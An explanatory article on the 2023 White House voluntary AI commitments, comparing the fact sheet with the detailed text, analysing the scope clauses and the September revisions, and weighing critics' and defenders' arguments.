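# How critics and defenders judged the 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

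## What the companies promised in July and September 2023

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises about safety testing, security and public reporting that leading AI companies made to US President Joe Biden's administration in 2023. Seven companies signed on 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024. The promises deal mostly with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They are a form of soft law, meaning norms, codes and pledges that guide conduct without legal force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies face no penalty for failing to comply with voluntary measures.

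Academics, campaign groups, journalists, lawyers and legislators immediately disagreed about what the promises were worth. Much of that disagreement depends on how the promises were worded. The White House published each round as a short press summary and a longer list, which contains limits that the summary leaves out.

### How the promises came about

The White House acted in the summer of 2023 because companies were releasing generative AI faster than Congress could pass laws on it, and Biden's aides did not want to repeat the government's late response to social media. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, made the comparison to social media in an interview for Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), saying "we've got to move fast".

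The promises grew out of a meeting on 4 May 2023 between Vice President Kamala Harris, senior officials and the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the readout that the White House (2023) issued that day, they mainly discussed openness about AI systems, how to check that the systems are safe, and how to protect them from attackers. The July promises covered all three topics. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that Biden and Harris had called the executives in to discuss the need for voluntary commitments, and that officials then worked on them with the companies. By 9 June Zients was telling interviewers that an announcement was near. Officials had chosen voluntary commitments partly because they worried that regulation would move too slowly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments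 Soon, White House Says* (2023). They also consulted twenty other governments, including those of the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya.

### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the longer list of the July promises, grouped under safety, security and trust.

**Safety.** The first commitment is to red-team AI models, using both company staff and outsiders. Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harmful or unintended things, for example by asking in many different ways for instructions it ought to refuse. Biden later gave the term an official definition, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The signatories promise a detailed red-teaming programme for all major public releases of new models within scope, and they undertake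 to give significant attention to five areas:

- whether the model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop, obtain or use
- whether it can help people find and exploit weaknesses in software
- what it can do when connected to other systems and tools, including control of physical equipment
- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The companies also promise to continue researching how AI systems reach their decisions and how to make them harder to misuse. They do not promise to hold a model back if it does badly in testing. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post by Ee and O'Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the commitments leave open how red-teaming results will affect the decision to release. A company could test a model thoroughly, find a serious problem and release the model anyway without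 breaking its promise to red-team.

The second commitment covers information sharing among companies and with governments. Signatories agree to set up or join a forum where they can develop common safety standards. The White House cited the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as an example of an existing standard. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of warnings about new dangers or about users' attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Signatories therefore commit to belonging to a forum, but the wording does not oblige them to share any particular piece of information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the July announcement.

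**Security.** The third commitment is to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards, so a developer permanently loses control of a stolen copy. Signatories promise to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property by limiting access to staff who need it for their jobs, running a programme to detect insider threats, and storing the weights in a suitably secure environment. The promise covers theft and leaks but does not stop a company from choosing to publish its weights, as Meta had done with some of its most advanced models. Ee and O'Brien counted the lack of any guidance on when to release these open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, among the most notable gaps.

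Under the fourth commitment, companies encourage outsiders to report flaws. They usually do this through a bug bounty, which NIST's glossary defines as a way of compensating people who report software errors that might allow a security breach. Signatories can set up bounties, contests or prizes for AI systems within scope, or add those systems to their existing bounty programmes. The reports can cover unsafe behaviour by a model as well as conventional software bugs.

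**Trust.** The fifth commitment is to help people recognise AI-generated audio and visual content. Signatories may watermark the content, attach provenance data, or do both. A watermark is a signal in the content itself, such as a visible or invisible pattern in an image's pixels. Provenance data records where the content came from and how it has changed. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) treats watermarks as one way of recording provenance and separately attached data, called metadata, as another. Watermarks are typically hard to remove, while metadata can be lost when a file moves between platforms. Signatories also promise tools for checking whether an item came from their own systems. The commitment covers only systems introduced after the company has developed its watermarking method, and it excludes content that people can readily tell from reality and the default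 voices of AI assistants.

The sixth commitment is to publish a report with each significant new model release within scope. The report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on matters such as fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Buchanan said the idea for these transparency reports, sometimes called model cards, came from civil society. Companies need to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that they are "responsible to publicly disclose". This exception has a sensible purpose, since a full account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one, but it leaves each company to decide what is responsible.

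The last two commitments are much looser, with no quantities, deadlines or named products. In the seventh, the companies promise to prioritise research on societal risks, and "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products), advancing privacy and protecting children. In the eighth, they agree to support the use of advanced AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyberattacks, and to back education and training for students and workers. Most of the companies were already doing something that could count towards each commitment.

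### The fact sheet and the detailed text

With each announcement, the White House issued a fact sheet that summarized the commitments for the press in short, broad sentences, and a longer, detailed text that listed them with their qualifications. Most news readers learned of the promises through the fact sheet.

In the July fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promise that their own staff and outside experts will test the security of "their AI systems before their release". Read alone, that sentence covers every AI system the seven companies make, but a scope clause in the detailed text narrows it. Where commitments "mention particular models", the clause limits them to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed OpenAI's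 GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. All of these were already on the market, so the clause excluded them. Three days after the announcement, CNAS (2023), a national-security think tank in Washington, pointed out the limit and noted that it appeared in an accompanying document.

The clause limits only five of the eight promises. The phrase "within scope" or "in scope" appears in the commitments on red-teaming, model weights, bug bounties, watermarking and public reports, in which the companies promised to do something definite to a model or system. It does not appear in the commitments on information sharing, societal research and society's great challenges, which are among the hardest to check.

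Other differences between the documents are smaller but run the same way:

- In the fact sheet, users will know when "content" is AI-generated. In the detailed text the promise extends to audio and visual content only, which leaves out text, the main product of a chatbot. Ee and O’Brien remarked that text-based disinformation could therefore remain a concern, while noting that text is technically difficult to watermark.
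- In the fact sheet, companies agree that it is vital to release weights only "when security risks are considered". The detailed text has no matching duty for intentional releases.
- In the fact sheet, companies commit to "rolling out AI that mitigates" bias and discrimination. In the detailed text they undertake research and general risk management.

The detailed list also has no exact equivalent of "before their release" and describes red-teaming as "for" major releases. This difference probably matters less than the others, because the sixth commitment refers to tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", and such tests make little sense after release.

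Where the two documents conflict, the detailed text is the better guide to what the companies promised, because OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduced it on the company's own website, including the scope clause. Under that text, companies "intend" the promises to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". It sets no other end date and provides for no review of progress.

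### What changed in September

The September fact sheet repeats July's promises almost word for word, and the sentence on testing AI systems before release is unchanged. The changes are in the White House's more detailed document, *Voluntary AI Commitments*.

| | July detailed text | September detailed text |
|---|---|---|
| Models in scope | More powerful than the current industry frontier | More powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model |
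| Subject | "AI technology" | "generative AI (foundation) model technology" |
| Companies' roles | No distinction | Responsibilities differ with a company's role in developing AI; risk management depends on each system's capabilities |
| Red-teaming | Significant attention to all five risk areas | Attention to them "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and in keeping with privacy laws, regulations and contracts |
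| Information sharing | No reference to privacy law or contracts | In keeping with privacy laws, regulations and contracts |
| Cover page on binding law | Yes | No |

Commitments three to eight are identical in both texts.

The new scope clause applies to models "more powerful than the current most advanced model" made by "the company making the commitment". This is stricter than the July clause for a company behind the leaders. Had Cohere signed the July text, the five scoped promises would not have applied to its models until it built one better than GPT-4. Under the September text, they apply to its next model that is more powerful than its own best, even if OpenAI's is better. Both clauses contain the word "current" without specifying whether it refers to the date of the promise or the date of each later release. If it refers to the date of each release, the threshold rises with every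 new model.

The other changes loosen the promises, which makes sense given who was signing. All seven July companies were developing large general-purpose models, while the September group also included a chip designer (Nvidia), a supplier of training data (Scale AI) and sellers of business software such as Salesforce and Palantir. A company whose model only drafts sales emails can reasonably spend little time on the risk of radiological weapons, and the "use case" wording allows for that. The reference to privacy law adds little, since companies have to obey the law anyway. The reference to contracts may weaken the promises more, because a company helps write its own contracts and could agree to terms that restrict outside testing or the sharing of the results.

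### How the White House described the promises

Administration officials said that new laws would have to follow the commitments. On the cover page of July's detailed text, the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that AI would require new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement. When the companies came to Washington, Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", and also "a promising step" with much more work to follow, including new laws and regulations (*Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In an Associated Press report from the same day, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) described them as an immediate way of addressing risks ahead of a longer push for legislation.

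Officials were less clear about what would happen to a company that broke its commitments in the meantime. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), Zients promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce them, but the outlet noted that the White House had no exact plan for doing so. Zients told Axios he wanted legislation that would give the government the authority to hold companies accountable and "hardwire these actions so that they're enduring".

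The emphasis shifted slightly in September. The detailed text no longer had a cover page, which had contained the sentence about binding obligations. In the new fact sheet, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said it was working on an executive order, which Biden could sign without Congress, and continuing to pursue bipartisan legislation.

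## The complaint that the promises were vague and changed little

Critics of the July announcement often objected both that the wording did not establish what a company had to do to comply and that the companies already did much of what they were promising. A promise can have one of these faults without the other. OpenAI already published safety reports on its main models, so even a precisely worded promise to publish them required little change. Sharing safety information with rivals and governments would have been new for some companies, but they could comply with the promise as worded by joining a forum.

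### Kevin Roose's review

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, made both objections in *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* (2023), which took the promises one at a time as they appeared in the fact sheet:

- Red-teaming: not really new, because all seven companies already tested their models before release, and vague about which tests they would run and who would run them. Roose still liked having a public pledge to continue. He wanted a standard set of tests and federal money to pay for them, because companies were funding and overseeing many of the tests of their own models.
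- Information sharing: also somewhat vague. Several companies already published papers about their models, but OpenAI had kept the size of GPT-4 secret, and Roose could not tell whether the pledge would change that. He also worried that a company describing a danger it had found might give someone ideas.
- Protecting model weights: straightforward and uncontroversial. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked online soon after its release.
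- Outside reporting of flaws: unclear. The promised reporting mechanism could be a feedback button in an app, a bug bounty like the one OpenAI had started that year, or something else.
- Watermarking: an interesting idea that left a lot open. Roose doubted that anyone could fully solve the problem of identifying AI-generated content but was glad the companies would work on it.
- Public reports: sensible, but with no indication of how often companies would report or in how much detail. Developers had also been surprised by what their own models could do, so they might not be able to describe a model's abilities in advance.
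- Research on societal risks: extremely vague, though likely to please people who wanted companies to put present harms such as bias ahead of doomsday scenarios.
- Society's great challenges: hard to disagree with. The complication is that frivolous-looking research sometimes turns out to matter, as when techniques from a program that played the board game Go later helped to predict the shapes of proteins.

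Roose thought the deal was mostly symbolic because nobody would enforce it and many of the promises matched precautions the companies were already taking. He still considered it a reasonable first step.

### What the wording left out

Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that there seemed to be no metrics or benchmarks for judging whether a company had kept its word, and that the White House could not provide a timeline for progress reports or outside checks. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's summary for clients, noted that the companies had not agreed on a common series of tests for red-teaming or a precise standard for watermarks.

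David Morar and Prem Trivedi (2023), of the think tank New America, were more generous about the wording. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, they gave the companies some credit for "reasonably detailed statements of intent" but considered the text vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. They asked for target dates for watermarks and public reports, arguing that companies competing fiercely to release products would otherwise have little reason to put transparency first. They also wanted interim reports, independent audits and agreed consequences for companies that fell short. A voluntary agreement could have included all of these without any new law.

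Tim Fist, a fellow at CNAS, wanted companies to be able to prove that they had done enough, especially on security, where he saw "a big difference between doing something on paper" and doing it well enough to reduce the risk. The companies promised to keep model weights in an "appropriately secure environment," but the detailed text does not specify which kinds of attackers they must keep out. A company could limit access to the weights with ordinary passwords and consider that appropriate, although stopping a foreign intelligence service would take far more.

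White House officials acknowledged that some of the commitments lacked specificity, according to CNN's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023). In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender suggested that the vagueness might reflect what the companies were willing to sign. When Wang and colleagues later tried to score the companies' compliance, they found that unclear wording was a core source of disagreement between their two scorers.

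### Who the independent experts are

The White House presented outside testing as a central part of the deal. According to the fact sheet, "independent experts" would carry out part of the testing, and in the detailed text companies promise a red-teaming programme that includes "drawing on independent domain experts". Jeremy Kahn, who covers AI for Fortune, asked who these experts would be and who would decide that they were independent. In their Associated Press report, O'Brien and Miller also noted the lack of detail about who would audit the technology.

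The only example of outside testing available in July was a public event planned for the next month at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. Some of the companies, including Google and OpenAI, would have their systems tested there, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). Beyond that, the outlet found no clear outline of who the outside testers would be or how they would be chosen. Zients said that "the key here is implementation and execution", which left the question to the companies.

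Kahn's question matters because independence depends on practical arrangements that the detailed text does not cover. A company can choose its testers, pay them, decide how long they have with the model and require them to keep their findings confidential. Even if a biologist working under those terms tested the model well and honestly, the public would learn only what the company chose to publish. The phrase "drawing on" is also weak, because a company could satisfy it by asking a few specialists to help write test questions and then running the tests itself. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, defended the commitments. But her *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) pointed out that companies have strong financial reasons to design evaluations that make their systems look good.

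### Testing and the decision to release

Ee and O'Brien noticed that the commitments did not tie a model's release to its red-teaming results. This is a more serious gap, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on who should do the testing.

Suppose red-teamers find that a new model gives a beginner useful help with growing a dangerous virus. For that finding to constrain the company, the company would need to have decided how much help is too much, who receives the result, and what has to happen before the model can go out. The detailed text covers none of this. Ee and O'Brien gave two examples of what was missing:

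- Companies did not promise to brief senior staff on red-teaming results before those staff made the final decision on release.
- They did not promise to let outside experts test the version they were about to release. Developers often continue training a model after the first tests, so an outsider who examined an early version may have tested something quite different from the product.

Ee and O'Brien thought it natural to assume that companies would take test results into account, but they objected to the lack of any formal process. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) noted that no outside group had to approve a release, and that companies had to report risks such as bias or inappropriate use but did not have to eliminate them.

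The detailed text does partly link test findings to the decision to release a model. The phrase "fitness for deployment" in the sixth commitment implies that someone at the company judges whether the model is fit, and readers of the published report could object if that judgement looked wrong. But they could object only after the release, and because of the exception for dangerous capabilities, the findings most likely to justify holding a model back are also the most likely to stay private.

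Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy for Biden, told CNN that outside red-teaming would "help pave the way for government oversight and regulation". Diamond explained that a government regulator or licensing body might eventually do the testing. That would close the gap, since a licensing body can refuse a licence, a power the testers of 2023 lacked.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a study from January 2024, compared earlier red-teaming methods and analysed public comments sent to NIST. It found no consensus on the scope of red-teaming, how to structure it or how to assess it. Some exercises led to a report, others to public disclosure or a fix. The study concluded that red-teaming can be valuable, but that using it to answer every regulatory concern "verges on security theater".

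### What the companies already did

The evidence that many of the promises described existing practice is fairly strong, and some of it comes from the administration. Officials acknowledged to CNN that some companies had already carried out some of the commitments. Diamond reported that most of the companies were already red-teaming their models internally, and Bloomberg Government wrote that the package "formalizes and expands" measures already under way at major AI firms.

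*AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described every commitment except watermarking as relatively easy to fulfil and suggested that some companies could already claim to have done so. Many established companies hired outsiders to test for safety and security, some published papers on the risks of their own research, and leading firms already had projects on major social problems.

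OpenAI is the clearest case, since it had a version of at least three of the eight promises in place before it signed. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the company has used outside red-teamers for its frontier models since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. It also described its red-teaming of GPT-4 in a system card, a published document about a model's risks and safeguards, and had the bug bounty that Roose mentioned.

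The White House replied that the commitments were still "pushing the envelope on what companies are doing", as quoted in Good Morning America's *Biden White House, tech companies launch new safeguards around emerging AI technology* (2023). An official quoted in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* claimed more modestly that they would change the status quo "in some cases".

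These accounts are compatible because the seven companies had different practices before the commitments. Diamond reported that the commitments were the first time all seven had agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. OpenAI already did this routinely, but a company that had tested only with its own staff would have to change. Watermarking was probably new work for most of them, since reliable tools hardly existed. The Frontier Model Forum was also new, but four companies could hardly have organised it from scratch in the five days after the announcement, so they may have planned it anyway.

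It is hard to measure how much the companies changed because the White House did not ask them to record what they were doing on 20 July 2023 or to report later on what they had added. Wang and colleagues recommended that future signatories publish such a report six months after making their promises, partly so that outsiders could tell whether the companies were doing anything they would not have done otherwise.

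### How precise each promise is

The vagueness complaint is easier to test because anyone can read the detailed text. Some of its verbs describe actions that a company either has or hasn't taken: "publish" a report, "establish" a bounty, "establish or join" a forum. Others, such as "prioritize", "support", "advance" and "work toward", are so broad that almost any related activity would count. The table ranks the commitments roughly from most to least precise.

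| Commitment | Most definite duty | What each company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Publish a report on each significant new model in scope, covering four listed subjects | Which releases are significant, how much detail to give, which dangerous capabilities to leave out |
| Outside reporting of flaws | Set up a bounty, contest or prize, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty | How much to pay and which flaws qualify |
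| Watermarking | Mark AI-generated audio and visual content, and build a tool that recognises it | What counts as "robust", and when the system will be ready |
| Model weights | Limit access by job and run a programme to detect insider threats | What counts as "appropriately secure" |
| Red-teaming | Have a detailed testing programme for major releases, with attention to five areas of risk | Which tests to run, which experts to use, what to do about bad results |
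| Information sharing | Set up or join a forum | What to share, if anything |
| Research on societal risks | None | Which research to do and how much |
| Society's great challenges | None | Which projects to support and how much |

The headings in the detailed text are a poor guide to how firm each promise is. The text under "Work toward information sharing" sets a simple duty to belong to a forum, which is more definite than the heading suggests. Despite its firm heading, the paragraph on "Commit to internal and external red-teaming" leaves almost every practical choice to the company.

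Some of the 2023 criticism applies better to the fact sheet than to the detailed text. Roose could not tell what a "robust reporting mechanism" would be, a phrase that appears in AGORA's copy of the fact sheet. The detailed text specifies bounties, contests and prizes. Roose and WilmerHale both complained that companies had not agreed how often to publish reports, but the detailed text ties reports to new releases, so a company that releases two significant models in a year has committed to two reports. Both were right that the necessary level of detail is unclear, since a company could cover the four required subjects in two pages or two hundred. Those subjects do not include the model's size or training data, so the commitments would not have made OpenAI disclose what it had withheld about GPT-4.

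The missing dates matter more for some promises than for others. A report is due when a model comes out, so outsiders know when to check for it. They can't do the same for watermarking, because a company has to label content only once it has developed its watermark, and the companies set no deadline for that. A company could work on its watermark for years and release several image generators in the meantime without breaking the promise as worded.

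A precise promise can also be hard to check from outside. Anyone can look for a published report or a bug bounty, but usually only people inside a company can tell whether it limits access to its model weights, and describing the safeguards fully in public could help a thief. Fist's proposal for ways to prove compliance addresses this problem, which more exact wording alone would not solve.

The complaint is therefore right about the last two commitments and largely wrong about public reports and bug bounties. It is partly right about red-teaming, the promise that received the most attention. An outsider could find out whether a company had a testing programme, but could not use the detailed text to judge whether it was any good.

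### The replies

Biden told the assembled executives that "these commitments are real, and they're concrete". Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws. Both descriptions fit the bounties and the reports, but they fit much less well with some of the items Biden had just listed. According to the White House transcript, these included "rooting out bias and discrimination, strengthening privacy protections, and shielding children from harm". The companies had made only a loose promise about privacy and children, in the seventh commitment, and had set no target for reducing bias.

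A better defence appears in the detailed text, where the White House wrote that evaluating models, including by red-teaming, was "an open area of scientific inquiry" and that "more work remains to be done". Officials could not write a standard test into the agreement if nobody had developed one that experts trusted. Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office, admitted to Axios that the government had no way of knowing whether a given AI product was safe, and called this "a bad place to be in". A hastily chosen test might also have done harm, because companies could have trained their models to pass it and then cited the score as evidence of safety. Zients told Bloomberg Government that the technology was "a moving target" and that officials would have to work out a further round of commitments as it changed.

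This defence explains why the companies did not agree on a pass mark for a bioweapons test, but not why the commitments lacked dates or failed to say who chooses the outside experts and who sees the results before a release. The White House could have settled these administrative matters without any scientific progress. Most of Morar and Trivedi's requests and both of Ee and O'Brien's examples were of this kind.

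The remaining reply, to the complaint that little was new, is that even a promise to continue an existing practice has some value because it makes the practice harder to drop. Before July 2023, a company could have quietly stopped using outside testers without breaking a promise to the government. Afterwards, journalists, legislators and its own employees could quote its promise back to it. Because seven competitors made the same promises at once, each also had a little less reason to fear that a rival would gain time by skipping the tests. Roose made a simple version of this argument when he welcomed the public pledge to continue testing.

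Good practices at technology companies were at risk of being dropped at the time. Nonnecke pointed out that trust and safety staff had been among the first to lose their jobs in the recent layoffs, that research had dwindled, and that new prices and usage limits had made it harder for outside researchers to study the companies' systems. She argued that the commitments would help reverse this, partly because companies had promised to invest in tools that give auditors and researchers access to data and models. But the only access tools the detailed text mentions are for checking whether content came from a company's own system.

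A written promise also protects a practice better when it is precise. If a company closed its bug bounty, outsiders would notice and could name the promise it had broken. But a company that halved its trust and safety team could reply that it had only committed "generally" to empowering the team and that the remaining staff had better tools. Vague wording may weaken a legal claim for much the same reason. The commitments therefore gave the least protection to the staff companies had most recently been cutting.

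## The complaint that most AI systems were left out

When the seven companies signed in July 2023, the five promises limited by the scope clause did not apply to any AI model that the public could use. Critics who read the detailed text noticed this within days. They also objected that companies could still publish a model's weights freely, that AI-generated text would carry no mark, and that several important developers had not signed.

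### What the July clause excluded

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the July clause limited the commitments to the next generation of generative models.

In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Tim Fist pointed out that the clause excludes any model no more capable than GPT-4, including models released later. If a company launched a chatbot in 2024 that matched GPT-4 and had a hundred million users, the promises to red-team it and publish a report would not apply. Fist thought the clause would probably also exclude narrow systems that lack GPT-4's range of abilities, such as a program that only designs molecules.

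The clause left the weights most worth stealing in July 2023 outside the third commitment, in which companies promise to protect unreleased weights "for models in scope". Those weights belonged to GPT-4 and its closest rivals, which were out of scope because they defined the frontier that a model had to beat. The companies had formally promised to guard only the weights of stronger models still in development. They had good commercial reasons to protect the existing models' weights anyway, since training a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars by Fist's estimate.

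The White House also did not specify how to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another. If a new model wrote better software than GPT-4 but was worse at almost everything else, its developer would decide whether it counted as more powerful. The clause's examples include four language models and one image generator, DALL-E 2, but no system that produces sound. Although the watermarking promise covers audio, a company launching a voice-cloning tool could not tell which existing product the tool had to be more powerful than for the commitments to apply.

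### Two readings of "current"

An invented example shows how much depends on whether "current" refers to the date of the promise or the date of each release.

Suppose a single score could measure a model's overall power, and that GPT-4, the strongest model on the market in July 2023, scores 100. Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, make the promises when their own best models score 95 and 70. Over the next year they release three models, and no other company releases anything stronger than GPT-4:

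- In January 2024, Alder releases a new flagship that scores 120.
- In March, Birch releases a new flagship that scores 110.
- In June, Birch releases a smaller, cheaper model that scores 90.

| Wording and reading | Alder's flagship (120) | Birch's flagship (110) | Birch's cheaper model (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July text, frontier as of July 2023 | In scope | In scope | Out |
| July text, frontier on the day of release | In scope | Out | Out |
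| September text, company's best model when it signed | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| September text, company's best model on the day of release | In scope | In scope | Out |

Birch's flagship is well ahead of GPT-4, so it is in scope if the frontier is fixed as of July 2023. If the frontier moves, Alder's January release has raised the threshold to 120, and Birch has no obligations under the five scoped promises. The September text removes this problem because it compares Birch's models only with each other. Birch's cheaper model is in scope only if it is compared with the model Birch had when it signed, which scored 70.

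The fixed reading of the July text is more natural. The White House named particular models as examples of the frontier, and Fist compared future releases with "today's best general-purpose AI system". The moving reading would also perversely require only the leading company to test its models, while a rival slightly behind could release something far beyond GPT-4 without testing it. But a company's lawyer could plausibly argue for the moving reading, because people usually use "frontier" for something that moves.

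In 2023, the critics were right that the promises excluded nearly every AI system, whether the threshold was fixed at GPT-4's level or rose with each new leading model. Their complaint weakens over time if the threshold is fixed, because more of each year's new models overtake GPT-4. It still holds if the threshold moves, since the promises then cover only the occasional model that outperforms all earlier ones.

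Wang and colleagues were able to score the companies' compliance without choosing between the readings. For promises about particular models, they looked at each company's flagship as of the end of 2024 and acknowledged that other models might also be in scope.

### Senator Warner's letters

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, made the most detailed case for covering more systems and more companies. He wrote to Biden on 24 July, three days after the announcement, in a letter reproduced in the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023). Warner applauded the commitments and thought they could "materially reduce" a range of security and safety risks. He wrote that Congress was ultimately responsible for making laws, and asked the administration to do three things in the meantime:

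- Extend all of the commitments to less capable models. Partly because more people use them, he argued, these models "can produce the most frequent examples of misuse and compromise". He added that the growing number of highly capable open-source models would benefit from similar promises before release.
- Obtain a set of "lightweight consumer-facing commitments" against the worst abuses. Companies would use their development practices, licence terms and monitoring to prevent sexual images of people made without their consent, social scoring, some real-time facial recognition, and help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.
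- Work more closely with companies on national security. AI developers had privately told senators that they would not know how best to report a suspected break-in, or a foreign group using their tools to write malware or mislead voters. Warner believed that the FBI and other agencies had the means to help but were not yet fully engaged. His committee had put a provision in a pending intelligence bill that would require a strategy for this.

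Warner gave no figures for his claim about less capable models, but it is plausible. A fraudster doesn't need the best model to write a convincing email, and a cheap or free model will attract more users of every kind. The White House had given more weight to the severity of misuse than to its frequency. A frontier model that helped one person make a pathogen could do more damage than a weaker model that helped thousands write scams. Warner's proposal would have covered both kinds of misuse but required more testing.

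Some of the abuses on Warner's list would have stayed outside the promises even without the capability threshold. The scope clause covers only models that generate content, while facial recognition and social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour, mostly rely on systems that classify people. Warner was therefore right to ask for separate promises on these. In 2024, according to Wang and colleagues, the White House secured voluntary commitments from companies on one of his subjects, image-based sexual abuse.

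On 16 August Warner (2023) wrote directly to thirteen companies. The seven signatories received nearly identical letters praising them for joining and asking each to extend all the July promises to its less capable models. Warner repeated his request for consumer-facing promises and explicitly asked for promises covering child sexual abuse material. He left out the request for a national security strategy, which was a job for the government. He observed that the July promises included many things he had asked AI companies for in April, when his requests included spending more on internal security and documenting their systems' capabilities, limitations and training data. The July promises do not require companies to disclose training data.

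The other six letters went to companies that had not signed: Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Warner told each that he had hoped to see it among the participants, and asked five questions:

1. Was the company talking to the administration about joining?
2. Was it already doing some or all of what the commitments described?
3. If not, was it willing to make them?
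4. Would it go further, above all by preventing the abuses on his consumer-facing list?
5. Which other commitments did it think were essential?

Sen. Mark R. Warner's office described the July commitments as "not fully comprehensive in scope or in participation" in its press release *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023).

Scale AI and Stability AI signed on 12 September, less than four weeks later, and Apple followed in July 2024. Databricks, Midjourney and Mistral are not among the sixteen signatories that Wang and colleagues scored. Midjourney's absence left a clear gap, because the watermarking promise did not cover one of the best-known image generators.

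It is hard to credit Warner's letters for Scale AI and Stability AI signing in September. The other six companies listed in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) signed without having received one. Officials may also have been talking to Scale AI and Stability AI before Warner wrote, a possibility he allowed for in his first question.

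### Reactions to the September round

The second round attracted less comment than the first. Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023) treated it as a sign of "growing industry momentum" behind the voluntary standards. Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, told the outlet that the company needed that momentum from the White House to advance its own initiatives. The watermarking promise suited Adobe's existing work leading the Content Authenticity Initiative, which develops ways to show when someone has used AI to create or edit content. Adobe also used the occasion to ask other companies to support the FAIR Act, a proposed law that would protect people's rights over their digital likenesses.

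Akash Jain, who ran Palantir's US government business, praised the administration in FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*. He said such discussions were essential to "enacting safeguards without stopping AI development".

Gizmodo's *Palantir Among First Tech Firms to Promise White House* was much more critical. It called the agreements vague and "relatively shallow" and objected that they did not require companies to disclose their training data. The article focused on Palantir, which had built data systems for US immigration enforcement and supplied software that Ukraine's military reportedly used to choose targets. Palantir sent Gizmodo a statement supporting the commitments but did not answer questions about its military and government contracts.

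The scoped promises did not cover most of what Gizmodo objected to in Palantir's business. A database that combines records about immigrants is not a generative model, so neither clause would cover it, however powerful it was. A reader who saw Palantir's name on the list could easily assume that the company had promised to test the products it was known for.

On the day of the announcement, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, at a hearing what the company was doing to make sure AI was used responsibly. According to Tiber Creek Group's *9.12 SJC Subcmte Hearing AI Oversight* (2023), he pointed to NeMo Guardrails, safety controls meant to stop Nvidia's language model from producing offensive material. NeMo Guardrails already existed, which fits the earlier complaint that companies were often promising what they already did.

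Nvidia and IBM signed within two months, which also weakened a theory from July. Emily Bender had suggested to Tech Brew (2023) that the two companies might be missing partly because they were less inclined to present language models as a step towards human-like general intelligence. A simpler explanation is that officials had started with the companies building the most capable models.

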